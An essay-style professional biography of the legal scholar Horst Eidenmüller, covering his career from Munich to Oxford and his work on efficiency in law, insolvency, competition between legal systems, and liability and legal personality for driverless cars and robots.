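# Horst Eidenmüller: A Professional Biography

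## Education and career from Munich to Oxford

Horst Eidenmüller (born 23 October 1963 in Munich) is a German legal scholar. He has held a chair in commercial law at the University of Oxford since 1 January 2015 and is a fellow of St Hugh's College. The Oxford Faculty of Law, in *Horst Eidenmüller*, lists his main fields as contract law, company and bankruptcy law, and alternative dispute resolution, and says he is known for his economic and empirical analysis of basic problems in them. It also credits him with pioneering research on how artificial intelligence affects commercial law, company law and business disputes. The faculty is his employer, but his publications do cover this range of subjects.

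Commercial law governs dealings between businesses, above all their contracts. Insolvency law, which Americans call bankruptcy law, determines which creditors get what when a debtor can no longer pay, and whether a company closes or survives. Alternative dispute resolution covers ways of ending a dispute without a court judgment. In mediation, a neutral person leads settlement talks but cannot impose a result. In arbitration, the parties choose a private tribunal, which gives a binding decision. Economic analysis of law is the study of the incentives that legal rules create and the costs and benefits that follow.

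Eidenmüller told the philosopher Eleanor Jerome, who interviewed him for the faculty's website, that most of his research concerns how people behave in a legal setting, especially in disputes, and how rationally they act (Jerome, 2023, *Horst Eidenmüller*).

### Training in Germany, England and the United States

Eidenmüller left grammar school in Ottobrunn, just outside Munich, in 1982. His average in the Abitur, the German school-leaving examination, was 1.0, the best possible. After military service he studied law at the universities of Munich and Vienna from 1983 to 1988. These dates, and most of those below, come from his *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to 2024.

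Eidenmüller took the first state examination, which German law students traditionally sit at the end of their studies, in Munich in 1988. He scored 13.33 out of 18 points, a "gut" (good) that put him in the top 1%. Examiners rarely award marks in the upper third of the scale. Candidates who pass must then complete two or more years of practical training with courts, public authorities and law firms, and pass a second state examination, before they can become judges or practise as lawyers.

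Before starting that training, he spent a year at Cambridge, where he took the LL.M., a master's degree in law, with first-class honours in 1989 and won the university's George Long Prize for Jurisprudence. His Cambridge college, Peterhouse, awarded him a research studentship, but he did not take it up and returned to Munich for the practical training, which lasted until 1992. In the second state examination that year, he scored 14.70 points, a "sehr gut" (very good), and came first of 845 candidates.

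His reasons for looking beyond German law go back to these student years. In *Law and Justice in the Digital Space*, a portrait by bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digitalisation where he was a fellow, he recalled an early interest in legal philosophy and legal theory, which he argued "inevitably" leads people to look beyond their own legal system. Globalisation was also accelerating in the 1980s, so England or the United States seemed to him a logical step. He had wanted to get away from the viewpoint of a typical German jurist. These reasons explain his year at Cambridge better than his move to Oxford at 51, though he continued to go abroad later in his career.

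His publications from the time fit the recollection. Eidenmüller's *List of Publications* begins in 1987, when he was still an undergraduate, with a sixteen-page article on how the American philosopher John Rawls tried to overcome utilitarianism, the view that the right rule is the one that produces the most total welfare. During his practical training he wrote three articles in English on the theory of rights of Roberto Unger, a legal theorist at Harvard. He also wrote for the *Modern Law Review*, a British journal, on the freedom of lawyers from other European Community states to work in West Germany. These subjects would have been of little use to most trainees preparing for a German state examination.

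Sources differ on when he worked at the consulting firm McKinsey. Eidenmüller says he was an associate in its Düsseldorf office in 1991–92, which overlaps with the end of his practical training. St Hugh's College, in *Professor Horst Eidenmüller*, also places the job before his doctorate. The Oxford Faculty of Law lists the job after the doctorate but dates it only to the 1990s. Nothing contradicts Eidenmüller's more exact dates, so they can stand.

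He then worked on a doctorate at Munich from 1992 to 1994. He spent much of the first year in the United States as a visiting scholar, at the University of California, Berkeley, from September to December 1992 and at Harvard Law School from January to June 1993. The thesis, *Effizienz als Rechtsprinzip* ("Efficiency as a Principle of Law"), deals with the possibilities and limits of the economic analysis of law. The university passed it *summa cum laude*, its highest distinction, and the thesis won the law faculty's prize for 1994. Three years later a jury of law professors named the published version one of the law books of the year. It reached a fourth edition in 2015, which is unusual for a dissertation.

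German scholars who want a chair have traditionally written a Habilitation, a second and larger thesis, after the doctorate. Successful candidates receive the *venia legendi*, permission to teach subjects named by the faculty. Eidenmüller worked on his Habilitation from 1994 to 1998, again at Munich, with a thesis on the rescue of distressed companies. His permission covered private law, commercial and corporate law, civil procedure, European law, private international law (the rules on which country's law applies to a case), comparative law, legal philosophy and legal sociology. The thesis won the Bavarian State Bank's academic prize in 1999. While writing it, he also won a University of Munich teaching award.

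When Jerome asked how he became an academic, Eidenmüller named one person, Andreas Heldrich, "the best teacher, speaker and legal writer I have met" and a pioneer of legal sociology in Europe. The two had published together since 1990, first on the legal problems of German reunification, in one article for a Japanese journal and another for an Austrian one. In 1995 they published a book on European regulation of telephone market research. Eidenmüller helped edit the volume of essays for Heldrich's seventieth birthday in 2005 and wrote an obituary of him for a leading comparative law journal in 2008.

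### Professor in Münster and Munich

Eidenmüller completed his Habilitation in Munich in 1998, held his first chair at the University of Münster from 1999 to 2003, and then returned to Munich as a professor. This path followed a German convention that universities do not give a chair to a scholar who has just completed the Habilitation in their own faculty. The scholar waits for an offer from another university and may return later.

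Eidenmüller's chair at Münster covered private law, civil procedure, and German and international business law, and was in the highest professorial pay grade. He also directed the university's institute of international business law and its centres for European private law and for negotiation and mediation. In 2003 he moved to the University of Munich (Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München, or LMU), to a chair in private law and in German, European and international company law.

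From 2007 to 2011 this chair was a research professorship. The German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, supported it with €412,600 under its programme for excellence in universities. Eidenmüller studied how European states compete when businesses can choose among their company and insolvency laws. He spent the academic year 2008–09 working on the same project as a fellow at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study where scholars from different disciplines work for a year on a project of their own. The institute describes his project in *Horst Eidenmüller*.

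Eidenmüller also worked on law reform during his Munich years. From 2004 to 2007 he sat on an expert commission that advised the German Federal Ministry of Justice on international company law, which determines, for instance, whether English or German rules govern a company registered in England but run from Germany. From 2007 to 2010 he belonged to the ministry's own commission on group insolvency, which concerns how to coordinate proceedings when several companies under common ownership fail together. According to *Horst Eidenmüller* (Munich Center for Dispute Resolution), he has also advised the European Commission on company and insolvency law reform.

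Eidenmüller also served on the board of the German association of private law professors from 2005 to 2013 and on the German Research Foundation's grants committee for research training groups from 2003 to 2009. The Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities made him a member in 2008.

### Oxford

Eidenmüller was a visiting professor at Oxford "on a continuing basis" from 2009 to 2014, before he took up the chair. According to bidt, he has commuted between Munich and Oxford since 2015.

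Sources differ on when Eidenmüller gave up the Munich chair. He gives the year as 2015, while the Oxford Faculty of Law, St Hugh's College and the Munich Center for Dispute Resolution give 2014. The difference is probably due to rounding, since either year would be reasonable if he held the Munich chair until the last day of 2014 and the Oxford chair from the first day of 2015.

Sources give the Oxford chair different names. The University of Oxford's regulation *Freshfields Professor of Commercial Law*, amended in 2013, names the post after the law firm Freshfields. St Hugh's College still used that title in *Professor Eidenmüller appointed to advise European Law Institute* (2019). Eidenmüller writes "Statutory Chair for Commercial Law", the Munich center calls him "Statutory Professor", and his faculty profile has "Professor of Commercial Law". At Oxford, a statutory professorship is an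 established chair that outlasts its holder, unlike a professor's title conferred on an individual. "Statutory" therefore describes the type of post and "Freshfields" identifies its benefactor, so both can apply to the same chair. The Oxford Faculty of Law writes in *Corporate partnerships* that the firm, "having funded the Chair in Commercial Law", now funds an outreach programme, but gives no reason for the change of title.

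Within the faculty, he has convened the commercial law teaching group since 2016 and chaired the business law research group since 2023. For two years between 2016 and 2023, he directed the examination board for Oxford's two main graduate law degrees. He has also been an academic editor of the *Oxford Business Law Blog* since 2016. The blog publishes short pieces on new research in company, financial and commercial law, and he has published short versions of several of his own articles there.

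He joined the European Academy of Sciences and Arts in 2016, in its class for social sciences, law and economics. St Hugh's College reported in *Professor Horst Eidenmüller elected to the European Academy of Sciences and Arts* (2016) that the academy had more than 1,700 members, which makes membership less exclusive than that of the Berlin academy. In 2016–17 he was also in a British working group on what Brexit would mean for the European Union's insolvency regulation. In 2019–20 he was in a group of experts that advised the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, on which company law projects to pursue.

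Throughout this period, Eidenmüller continued the visits abroad that had begun with his doctorate. The dates in the table come from Eidenmüller himself up to 2024 and from the Oxford Faculty of Law for 2026.

| Year | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Peterhouse, Cambridge | Visiting fellow |
| 2007 | Cambridge | Herbert Smith Visiting Professor |
| 2011 | Harvard and Tulane | Visiting professor |
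| 2013 | Chicago | Fellow, Institute for Law and Economics |
| From 2013 | New York University | Global visiting professor |
| 2014 | Stanford | Visiting professor |
| 2018 | Columbia | Visiting professor |
| 2019 | Chicago | Visiting professor |
| 2023 | Columbia | Visiting professor |
| 2023–24 | Chicago | Coase-Sandor research fellow |
| 2026 | Stanford | Visiting position |

The faculty dates his latest stay at Chicago to 2024–25, a year later than he does. The two entries may refer to one fellowship or two. His American visits have mostly been to law schools that are strong in economic analysis of law, especially Chicago. This suits a scholar who made his name with a thesis on efficiency.

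Alongside his university posts, Eidenmüller has worked as an arbitrator and mediator since 1995, when he was still a Habilitation candidate. The Oxford Faculty of Law credits him with more than 40 commercial disputes as arbitrator and more than 60 as mediator. St Hugh's College gives the figures as more than 30 and more than 50, which seems to be an older count. The higher counts average a little over three cases a year over three decades. Some of the arbitrations followed the rules of the German Arbitration Institute, the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris or the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law. Others were ad hoc, meaning that no institution administered them.

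Besides his stay at Stanford, Eidenmüller gained a committee seat and a prize in 2026. Since 2009 he has been a research associate of the European Corporate Governance Institute, an international network of researchers who study how companies are run and controlled. In February 2026 the Oxford Faculty of Law announced that he would join the committee that selects the institute's research members. The committee has four members, two from finance and two from law, and meets twice a year to judge applications and nominations. The role carries some influence because research members hold residual control of the institute and set its research agenda, as the faculty explained in *Professor Horst Eidenmüller to serve on ECGI Appointment Committee*.

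In July he won a teaching excellence award from Oxford's Social Sciences Division, mainly for "Commercial Negotiation and Mediation", a course he had introduced in 2015, his first year in the chair. The judges praised the course's mix of theory and practice and his care for students. In *Professor Horst Eidenmüller wins Social Sciences Teaching Excellence Award* (2026), the Oxford Faculty of Law quotes Eidenmüller as saying that he saw the prize "above all" as recognition of the importance of negotiation and mediation.

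## Economic analysis, insolvency and competition between legal systems

### Efficiency and its limits

Economic analysis of law reached Germany from the United States in the 1970s, and Eidenmüller wrote his doctoral thesis on whether German lawyers should accept it. In the introduction to *Effizienz als Rechtsprinzip* (1995, fourth edition 2015), he reduces the approach to three claims: people respond to legal rules rationally and in their own interest, so a legal penalty works like a price; rules should be judged by whether they raise or lower society's wealth; and courts as well as legislators should apply that test.

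Many German lawyers rejected the economic analysis of law. German legal scholars wrote mainly for judges, who apply existing law to past disputes. They had less to offer legislators, who must predict what a new rule will do. Karl-Heinz Fezer declared economic analysis incompatible with a liberal understanding of law. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker attributed this hostility to self-interest. He wrote to Eidenmüller in 1993 that his own economic policy would make 80% of lawyers superfluous, so they had to resist it. Eidenmüller thought this explanation too easy, because the critics might have a point.

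Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few legal rules meet this standard, since almost every rule leaves somebody worse off. Economic analysts of law therefore often use the weaker Kaldor–Hicks test of efficiency. A change passes this test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay that compensation. The most efficient rule is then the one with the largest total gains minus total losses, regardless of who gains or loses.

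Suppose a factory gains 60 a year from permission to emit smoke, and its neighbours would pay at most 40 a year for clean air. Permission raises total wealth by 20, but the neighbours lose something worth 40 to them and receive no compensation. Defenders of efficiency reply that people gain from some rules and lose from others, so nearly everyone gains overall. Eidenmüller examines this argument in the thesis, along with the difficulty that some people may lose repeatedly.

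The test also has a measurement problem, because people tend to demand more for giving up what they have than they would pay to acquire it. If the neighbours already hold a right to clean air, they might refuse to sell it for less than 90. Smoke then costs more than it brings in, and a ban becomes the efficient rule. The result therefore depends on who holds the right at the start, which is a serious weakness in a test that is supposed to tell legislators who should hold it. In the foreword to the fourth edition, Eidenmüller still asks which of the two prices a legislator should use for clean air.

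Efficiency rests on utilitarianism, the subject of Eidenmüller's first article as a student. Utilitarians need to add up welfare across people, and he considers three ways to put it on a common scale: the basic goods a person has, introspection and observed behaviour. He also discusses basic rights, which are hard to secure if a large enough benefit to others can outweigh them, and asks why anyone should maximise total utility. Counting money instead of welfare makes the addition easier but gives more weight to people who can afford to pay more.

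Eidenmüller concludes that law cannot and must not follow efficiency alone. He also accepts some paternalistic laws, which protect people from their own choices. Such a law is legitimate if it promotes freedom or protects personal attributes that nobody may give away. A ban on selling oneself into slavery would be a clear example.

Eidenmüller would leave efficiency mainly to legislators. He compares legislators with courts on democratic legitimacy, equal treatment, and competence, which includes knowing the facts and coordinating rules with one another. In his view, American judges have more room for economic reasoning than German judges, partly because American judges work in a system of case law. German judges can consider efficiency where a statute pursues it, where they must decide how much care the law requires of someone, or where they fill a gap in a contract. In a negligence case,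 for instance, a judge could compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. A €100 railing is worth building if it removes a 1% risk of a €20,000 injury, because the expected loss is €200.

One objection to this division of labour is that legislators listen to lobbies, which may have little interest in total wealth. Eidenmüller discusses interest groups in the thesis but still prefers parliament. Economists can also reply that freedom, his alternative to efficiency, settles fewer disputes than it seems to. Giving the factory more freedom leaves its neighbours with less, so a legislator who sets efficiency aside still needs some way to choose between them.

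Reviewers took the book seriously. In 1997 Claus Ott, a scholar of law and economics, called it "a major challenge to every scholar in this interdisciplinary field of research". The publisher, Mohr Siebeck, quotes this line in its advertising, so it gives only the favourable part of his verdict. Still, Ott had reason to be less generous, because Eidenmüller had quoted the textbook Ott wrote with Hans-Bernd Schäfer as an example of the claim that efficiency ranks above other legal aims, such as legal certainty. The economist Dieter Schmidtchen responded in 1998 with a seventeen-page article of the same title.

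Eidenmüller left the text unchanged in 2015 because he thought its results still held. By then psychologists had shown that people make systematic mistakes, and governments had begun to "nudge" them towards better decisions. In the new foreword he calls some of this advice almost naive. He thought behavioural economists still had to explain why a person's long-term wish for good health should count for more than the same person's wish for a pleasant evening.

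### Creditors in a prisoner's dilemma

In his Habilitation thesis, *Unternehmenssanierung zwischen Markt und Gesetz* ("Company Rescue between Market and Statute", 1999), Eidenmüller turned to reorganisation, which means rescuing a distressed company by changing its debts and ownership instead of selling off its assets. The subtitle describes the thesis as a study of "cooperation duties". In 1995 he had already written about duties to renegotiate contracts, and in 1996 he published an article on banks in a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated.

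For example, two banks might each have lent 50 to a firm worth 80 if it continues and 60 if the creditors break it up. Each bank can wait or collect its debt at once.

| | Bank B waits | Bank B collects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A waits** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 10, B gets 50 |
| **Bank A collects** | A gets 50, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

Bank A does better by collecting, whatever Bank B does. If B waits, A gets 50 by collecting and 40 by waiting. If B collects, A gets 30 by collecting and 10 by waiting. The same is true for B, so both collect and get 30 each. Together they get 20 less than if both had waited, because the firm is worth that much more if it keeps operating.

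A duty to cooperate changes these numbers. If a bank that collects alone must pay the other 30 in damages, the difference between 40 and 10, it keeps only 20 of its 50, which is less than the 40 it would have received by waiting. A bank that waits gets 40 even if the other collects, because the damages are added to its 10. Waiting is now the better choice whatever the other bank does, and the firm survives.

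Even if nobody rushes, one creditor can hold out. The firm owes 100 and is worth 80, so the banks have to give up 20 between them. Bank A may insist on its full 50 and leave B with 30, knowing that B would get no more from a break-up. If each bank tries this, the rescue can fail.

One argument against a duty to cooperate is that each bank lent on the understanding that it could enforce its own claim, and it may charge more for credit if a court can later take that right away. Banks can also agree in advance to act together. The illustration also depends on everyone knowing that the firm is worth 80 as a going concern. If it is worth only 45, the bank that collects early is right, and a duty to wait would destroy value. Judges would have to estimate the firm's value in the middle of a crisis, and Eidenmüller's own thesis gives reasons to doubt that courts are well placed to make economic forecasts.

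He returned to the idea in 2020 with Kristin van Zwieten, an Oxford colleague in law and finance. Covid lockdowns had left many sound firms unable to pay their debts, and formal bankruptcy can cost a viable firm up to 20% of its value. In *COVID-19 and Beyond*, a post on the Oxford Law Blogs, the two proposed a general duty for creditors to cooperate in a workout, a restructuring agreed out of court. Creditors would at least have to negotiate in good faith, and might have to accept a plan if it left nobody worse off than bankruptcy would and respected the ranking of claims. A creditor who blocked such a plan in order to get more money could be liable if the firm then went bankrupt.

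The condition that nobody should lose is the Pareto test, which is much stricter than Kaldor–Hicks. It removes the thesis's main objection to efficiency, that some people lose so that others can gain. In the illustration, the plan that gives each bank 40 would pass, because a break-up brings only 30. But the test compares the plan with a bankruptcy that has not happened, so the court still has to estimate values.

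Van Zwieten and Eidenmüller also limited the duty to the period after the debtor or a group of creditors had started a workout, because a creditor who enforces a claim early gives the others a useful warning. They thought the law would usually have no reason to step in if creditors reached agreement by themselves, but they doubted that private arrangements were enough. A clause in a bond binds only the holders of that bond, and informal codes of conduct had worked best when a handful of banks held most of the debt, which was no longer usual.

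They wrote that neither American nor British courts had imposed such duties. They suggested an implied contractual term of good faith, or an extension of negligence or partnership law, and admitted that judges would have to stretch existing doctrine. If the courts would not impose the duties, emergency legislation could. The case for a permanent duty is weaker than the one they made in 2020, because their point about scattered creditors also applies in normal times but their point about the large number of failing firms does not.

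Germany dealt with part of the problem by statute, in a reform that came into force on 1 January 2021. The reform mainly implements a European Union directive on early restructuring, according to *Die Reform des Sanierungs- und Insolvenzrechts in Deutschland* by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2021). Another firm, Milbank, wrote in *The New German Stabilisation Restructuring Regime* that the new procedure closes the gap between consensual workouts and full insolvency proceedings. A company can now bind some dissenting creditors without such proceedings, which reduces the need for a general duty to cooperate. Eidenmüller is a co-editor of a commentary on the new law.

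### Bail-outs in the Covid crisis

A duty on lenders does little for a firm whose trouble does not come from its loans. A restaurant in lockdown could default because rent and wages continued while its income stopped. In *Bail-outs and Bail-ins are better than Bankruptcy*, Van Zwieten, Eidenmüller and Sussman (2020) argued that ordinary reorganisation procedures suit such firms badly. Legislators designed those procedures for financial debt, on the assumption that the firm can meet its running costs in the meantime. With so many firms in trouble at once, their assets might also sell for less than they were worth.

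The three authors preferred two other forms of relief, bail-outs and bail-ins. In a bail-out, the state offers to take over some of a firm's liabilities at taxpayers' expense. In a bail-in, it orders creditors, landlords or others to forgive or postpone some of what the firm owes them. The authors disagreed with several American scholars who recommended Chapter 11, the reorganisation procedure in United States bankruptcy law. They were also wary of adapting reorganisation law to the pandemic, since rules that favoured debtors in an emergency might stay in force afterwards.

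In *Finding the Right Answer to Macro Crises*, Prusko and Ehmke (2023) criticised Germany's policy of preventing insolvencies during the pandemic. They argued that it encouraged unwelcome risk-taking, kept resources in the wrong businesses and removed pressure to change. Wolfram Prusko, a practising lawyer, had earlier worked with Eidenmüller on a study of competition between insolvency laws. In a blog post, van Zwieten, Eidenmüller and Sussman said they shared concerns about bail-outs and noted that younger generations would have to pay for the relief through their taxes.

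This was a considerable concession, though the 2020 paper had already called for relief in proportion to need. It is hard to know which firms will recover, and a ministry awarding grants quickly is no better informed than a bankruptcy judge. In *What Can Restructuring Laws Do*, Eidenmüller (2023) proposed making firms more resilient to shocks and developing agreed principles for bail-outs. He also wrote with Javier Paz Valbuena about the cases of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse and the wind turbine maker Siemens Gamesa.

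### Law as a product

Until the late 1990s, companies in most European countries had to use the company law of the place where they had their headquarters. From 1999 the European Court of Justice struck down such restrictions in a series of judgments, so the founder of a business in Munich could now register it in England. Eidenmüller's research professorship in Munich dealt with the resulting rivalry between states, known as regulatory competition.

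He set out the idea in 2009 in an article and in a talk at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, both titled "Recht als Produkt" ("Law as a Product"). His example was an Italian entrepreneur in Berlin who runs an English company, borrows under New York law, sends disputes to arbitration in Switzerland and, if insolvent, files for personal bankruptcy in France. States have a reason to attract such people, because popular laws bring work to local lawyers and accountants, who pay taxes. Eidenmüller reported that more than one in five German firms was choosing to incorporate abroad, presumably meaning new firms.

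Eidenmüller argued that competition between legal systems can work as a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which company law is best, but the choices of many businesses may reveal it. He thought this process could fail if a choice harms third parties, such as a supplier who had no say in it, or if one party to a contract finds it too much trouble to learn what the chosen law contains, as most consumers would. In these cases, he thought legislators might have to limit the choice.

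American lawyers had argued for decades about competition between states to attract company registrations. More than half of the 500 largest listed American companies are registered in Delaware, a small state. William Cary argued in 1974 that states compete by pleasing the managers who decide where to register, at the expense of shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition improves company law. Later researchers used share prices to try to settle the question, and Eidenmüller adopted their method for Europe.

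### The European company studies

From October 2004, businesses could choose a new legal form, the European company, or Societas Europaea (SE). Riesenhuber (2012), in *European Company (Societas Europaea)*, describes it as a public limited company under European law with capital of at least €120,000. National law fills the many gaps in the European rules.

Eidenmüller, Engert and Hornuf (2009), in *Incorporating under European Law*, investigated why firms chose the European Company (SE), using a telephone survey of German users and a statistical comparison of countries. They found strong evidence that firms wanted to soften the effect of codetermination, the right of employees to seats on a company's supervisory board. In Germany this right begins at 500 employees, and above 2,000 it extends to half the seats. A company that becomes an SE before it reaches a threshold can keep its existing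 arrangement as it grows. Firms also seemed to value the choice of board structure and the freedom to move for tax reasons. The study found no support for the idea that firms used the SE to choose the best national law to fill gaps in the European rules. Eidenmüller, Engert and Hornuf thanked 26 interview participants, so the survey was small, and managers may not always give their real reasons.

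In a second study, *The Societas Europaea*, Eidenmüller, Engert and Hornuf (2009) examined how investors reacted to companies' decisions to become SEs. They identified 33 listed companies that had announced the change by 1 February 2009 and dropped three that had changed just before going public. For the other 30, they used share prices from 230 to 30 days before the announcement to estimate how each share normally moved with its market. They then compared the predicted price with the actual price around the announcement. The difference, called the "abnormal return", is the part of the movement that the general market does not explain.

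By the day after the announcement, the shares had gained on average about 1.2% more than predicted. Over longer periods, up to eight days after the announcement, this average excess gain reached 3.0%. Most of these results were significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that large less than one time in twenty. From the ninth day on, the average no longer differed reliably from zero.

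The reactions varied a lot between companies. On the day of the announcement, fifteen of the shares did better than predicted and fifteen did worse. Porsche's shares alone account for about a quarter of the average gain by the following day. The authors also reported that the effect grew from a loss of 0.34% in 2003 to a gain of 2.09% in 2008, and suggested that investors were becoming familiar with the SE. But the evidence for a trend is weak, because the 2003 figure comes from a single company, the bank Nordea, and the 2004 figure from two.

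The reason for the rise in share prices was also unclear. The nine German firms with the most to gain from escaping codetermination did slightly worse than average, although their gains should have been the largest if investors welcomed that escape. German companies overall gained 1.7%, against 0.3% for the others, but the difference was only weakly significant. Companies that used the SE to merge across borders or move their registered office also gained less than average. Eidenmüller and his colleagues acknowledged this but still concluded that the European Community should offer firms more choice.

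The data do not fully support that recommendation. The companies in the sample had chosen the SE, so their results are weak evidence about firms that did not. Share prices also reflect only what shareholders expect to gain. Employees or creditors could have lost as much or more, in which case the change would fail even the Kaldor–Hicks test. The study does provide some evidence against the fear that managers were using the new freedom to harm shareholders.

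### The rise and fall of competition in insolvency law

Competition between insolvency laws developed differently. In 2005 Eidenmüller published an article on free choice in European insolvency law, and by 2009 he considered this choice more or less a reality. Companies could influence where their proceedings took place and thus which law applied. In his project description for the Wissenschaftskolleg, he describes London as the leading forum for the insolvency of international groups.

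Ten years later he published an article on the "rise and fall" of this competition in the European Union. Two changes had worked against it. Britain, the most successful supplier, was about to leave the Union, and in 2018 Eidenmüller had called this loss for legal innovation "collateral damage" of Brexit. The 2019 directive behind the German reform also required every member state to offer an early restructuring procedure, so distressed companies had less reason to go abroad for one.

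It is harder to establish whether creditors lost by this. A company that took its case to London may have found a better procedure there, or merely one that its managers or largest lenders preferred. Counting the cases that London attracted is not enough to settle the question, which would require comparing what creditors recovered there with what they would have recovered at home.

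## The turn to robots and artificial intelligence

Eidenmüller began working on robots in 2016, the year after he moved to Oxford. On 21 April he gave a talk at BMW in Munich, *Whose Fault?*, about who should pay when a fully autonomous car causes an accident. On 9 June he used driverless cars as the main example in his inaugural lecture at Oxford, and on 13 July the Munich newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* printed his article "Wenn Maschinen töten" ("When Machines Kill"). He then turned the lecture into an article, *The Rise of Robots and the Law of Humans* (2017).

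Eidenmüller reports that an Oxford research fund gave him £10,408 in 2017 for "Mechanisation of Law", a two-year series of workshops on AI and law. That year he also joined an advisory council on emerging technologies at acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering. In 2019–20 he sat on an expert panel for a World Economic Forum project on regulating AI. In March 2021 he became one of the first international fellows at bidt, where he worked on a book about algorithms and law. He told bidt that he had applied because he wanted to exchange views with colleagues working on the same questions.

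### Who should pay when a driverless car crashes

In the lecture, Eidenmüller asked which liability rule a legislator should choose if it could start from scratch. He considered five options for who should be liable: nobody, the car maker, the supplier of the AI, the owner, and the car itself.

If nobody is liable for accidents involving driverless cars, victims bear their own losses. Car makers then have no reason to treat accidents as a cost, so they build too many cars and sell them too cheaply. Eidenmüller added that many people might refuse to buy or use driverless cars under such a rule.

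Eidenmüller wanted the makers of self-driving cars to be strictly liable, which means that they must pay for harm even if no one proves they were careless. The maker knows the technology best and can weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit. He pointed to Google, which quickly worked out why one of its cars had hit a bus in California in early 2016.

The alternative is to hold the maker liable only if it was careless. Courts would then have to decide how much care a firm should take with a new and complex technology, which is very difficult. A fault rule also does not limit the number of cars on the road. Suppose a driverless car costs €30,000 to build and, even with every reasonable precaution, causes €1,000 of damage over its life. Under a fault rule, a careful maker pays none of this and can sell the car for €30,000. A customer who values it at €30,400 will buy it, although the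 car costs society €600 more than it is worth to him. Under strict liability, the price rises to €31,000 and he does not buy it.

Eidenmüller did not want victims to sue the AI supplier, because it is hard to tell which part of a complex machine caused a crash and the car maker controls the whole system. If the supplier was at fault, the car maker can recover what it paid under its contract with the supplier. He wanted the law to require product liability insurance, so that victims would be protected if the car maker went bankrupt.

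The owner of a self-driving car no longer drives but still decides how often the car is on the road. If each kilometre causes one cent of expected damage, a taxi that covers 100,000 kilometres a year causes €1,000 of expected damage, and a private car that covers 10,000 causes €100. If the maker adds the same amount to the price of both cars, the private owner subsidises the taxi firm, which has no reason to cut unnecessary trips. Eidenmüller suggested either making owners share the liability or selling each car with insurance whose premium depends on the maker, the model and the owner's use of it. Insurers already offered policies based on a "black box" that records distance, speed and time of day.

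The proposal's weak point is that the victim must still show that the car was defective. If a driverless car swerves to avoid a child and hits a cyclist, a court has to decide how well the car should have driven before it can call the software defective. This is close to the question about proper care that Eidenmüller wanted courts to avoid.

### The European rule

Eidenmüller noted in 2017 that his proposal largely matched the European Union's 1985 product liability directive. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 directive for products that firms place on the market after 8 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product.

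| Question | Eidenmüller's proposal | Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the victim prove carelessness? | No | No |
| Must the victim prove a defect? | Yes | Yes, but courts presume one in some cases |
| Can the victim sue the supplier of a faulty component? | No, only the car maker | Yes, as well as the car maker |
| Must the maker have insurance? | Yes | No such duty |
| Do owners who use the car more pay more? | Yes | No rule on this |

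The directive's presumptions address part of the problem of proof. A court must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The maker may rebut either presumption. The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A maker that controls the software updates cannot escape liability by proving that the defect arose later.

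The directive's treatment of component suppliers serves victims better than Eidenmüller's rule. A victim who can sue two firms is less likely to be left with only a bankrupt one to sue, and the firms can settle their shares afterwards. His rule is safer on insurance, because the directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through a special scheme if every liable firm is insolvent.

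The largest gap is that the directive excuses a maker if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The 1985 directive contained a similar defence, and in 2020 Eidenmüller and a co-author opposed it for companies run by AI because it turns strict liability into liability for negligence in practice. The objection applies equally to cars that learn, since their makers cannot fully foresee what they will do. Member states may exclude the defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it, so a national parliament could still adopt the stricter rule for driverless cars.

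### Legal personality for robots

The fifth candidate, the car itself, could pay damages only if it owned something. To own property or make contracts, it would need legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Eidenmüller admitted that the idea sounded fanciful, but cited a case of the authorities treating a machine as a suspect. A robot in a Swiss art installation had bought ecstasy and a fake Hungarian passport online, and in 2015 the St Gallen police arrested the robot instead of the artist. They released it after three months.

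Eidenmüller thought that a society's answer would depend on its "deep normative structure". In a post on the Oxford Law Blogs, *Robots' Legal Personality*, he defined this as the shared value judgments and ideas that shape the society. If the structure is utilitarian, he argued, smart robots should get legal personality in the not too distant future. He was not recommending this. He had criticised utilitarianism since his doctoral thesis, and a footnote in the 2017 article calls it "a much disgraced legal philosophy".

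He made the conditional claim for several reasons. Smart robots act much as people would in similar situations. People treat robots that look human as if they were human, so protecting such robots might discourage cruelty to people. Companies already have legal personality, and robots seem no less real than companies. The law could also tie each car's legal personality to liability insurance and punish the car by detaining it, destroying it or taking away its legal capacity.

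Even a utilitarian could reject this conclusion. If a car worth €20,000 causes an injury of €500,000 and nobody else is liable, the victim loses €480,000 and the maker has less reason to build a safer car. Insurance would cover the victim, but somebody has to pay the premium, and Eidenmüller's analysis of accidents suggests that the maker should. Legal personality would then add little, so a utilitarian who accepted his argument for strict liability would probably see no need for it.

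His own case against robot personality begins with the claim that only humans understand what rights and obligations mean. A car that stops at a red light conforms to a rule but does not follow it, because following a rule requires understanding its meaning. Eidenmüller drew on the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that a machine could manipulate symbols perfectly without knowing what they stand for, and on Hubert Dreyfus, who held that thinking needs a kind of common sense that nobody can write down as rules. Eidenmüller concluded that robots do not practise hermeneutics, the interpretation of texts, and "never will".

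Part of this argument is now out of date. AI systems in 2026 can explain an unfamiliar contract clause, apply it to new facts and give reasons for their reading. They learned much of the necessary common sense from examples, without anyone writing it down as rules, so Dreyfus's point is no longer much of an obstacle. Searle's point still stands, because he accepted that a machine might give perfect answers without understanding them. But this also means that no performance could refute it, so a court or legislator would find it hard to use as a test. The law does not apply such a test to people either, since a newborn can inherit a house without understanding what ownership is.

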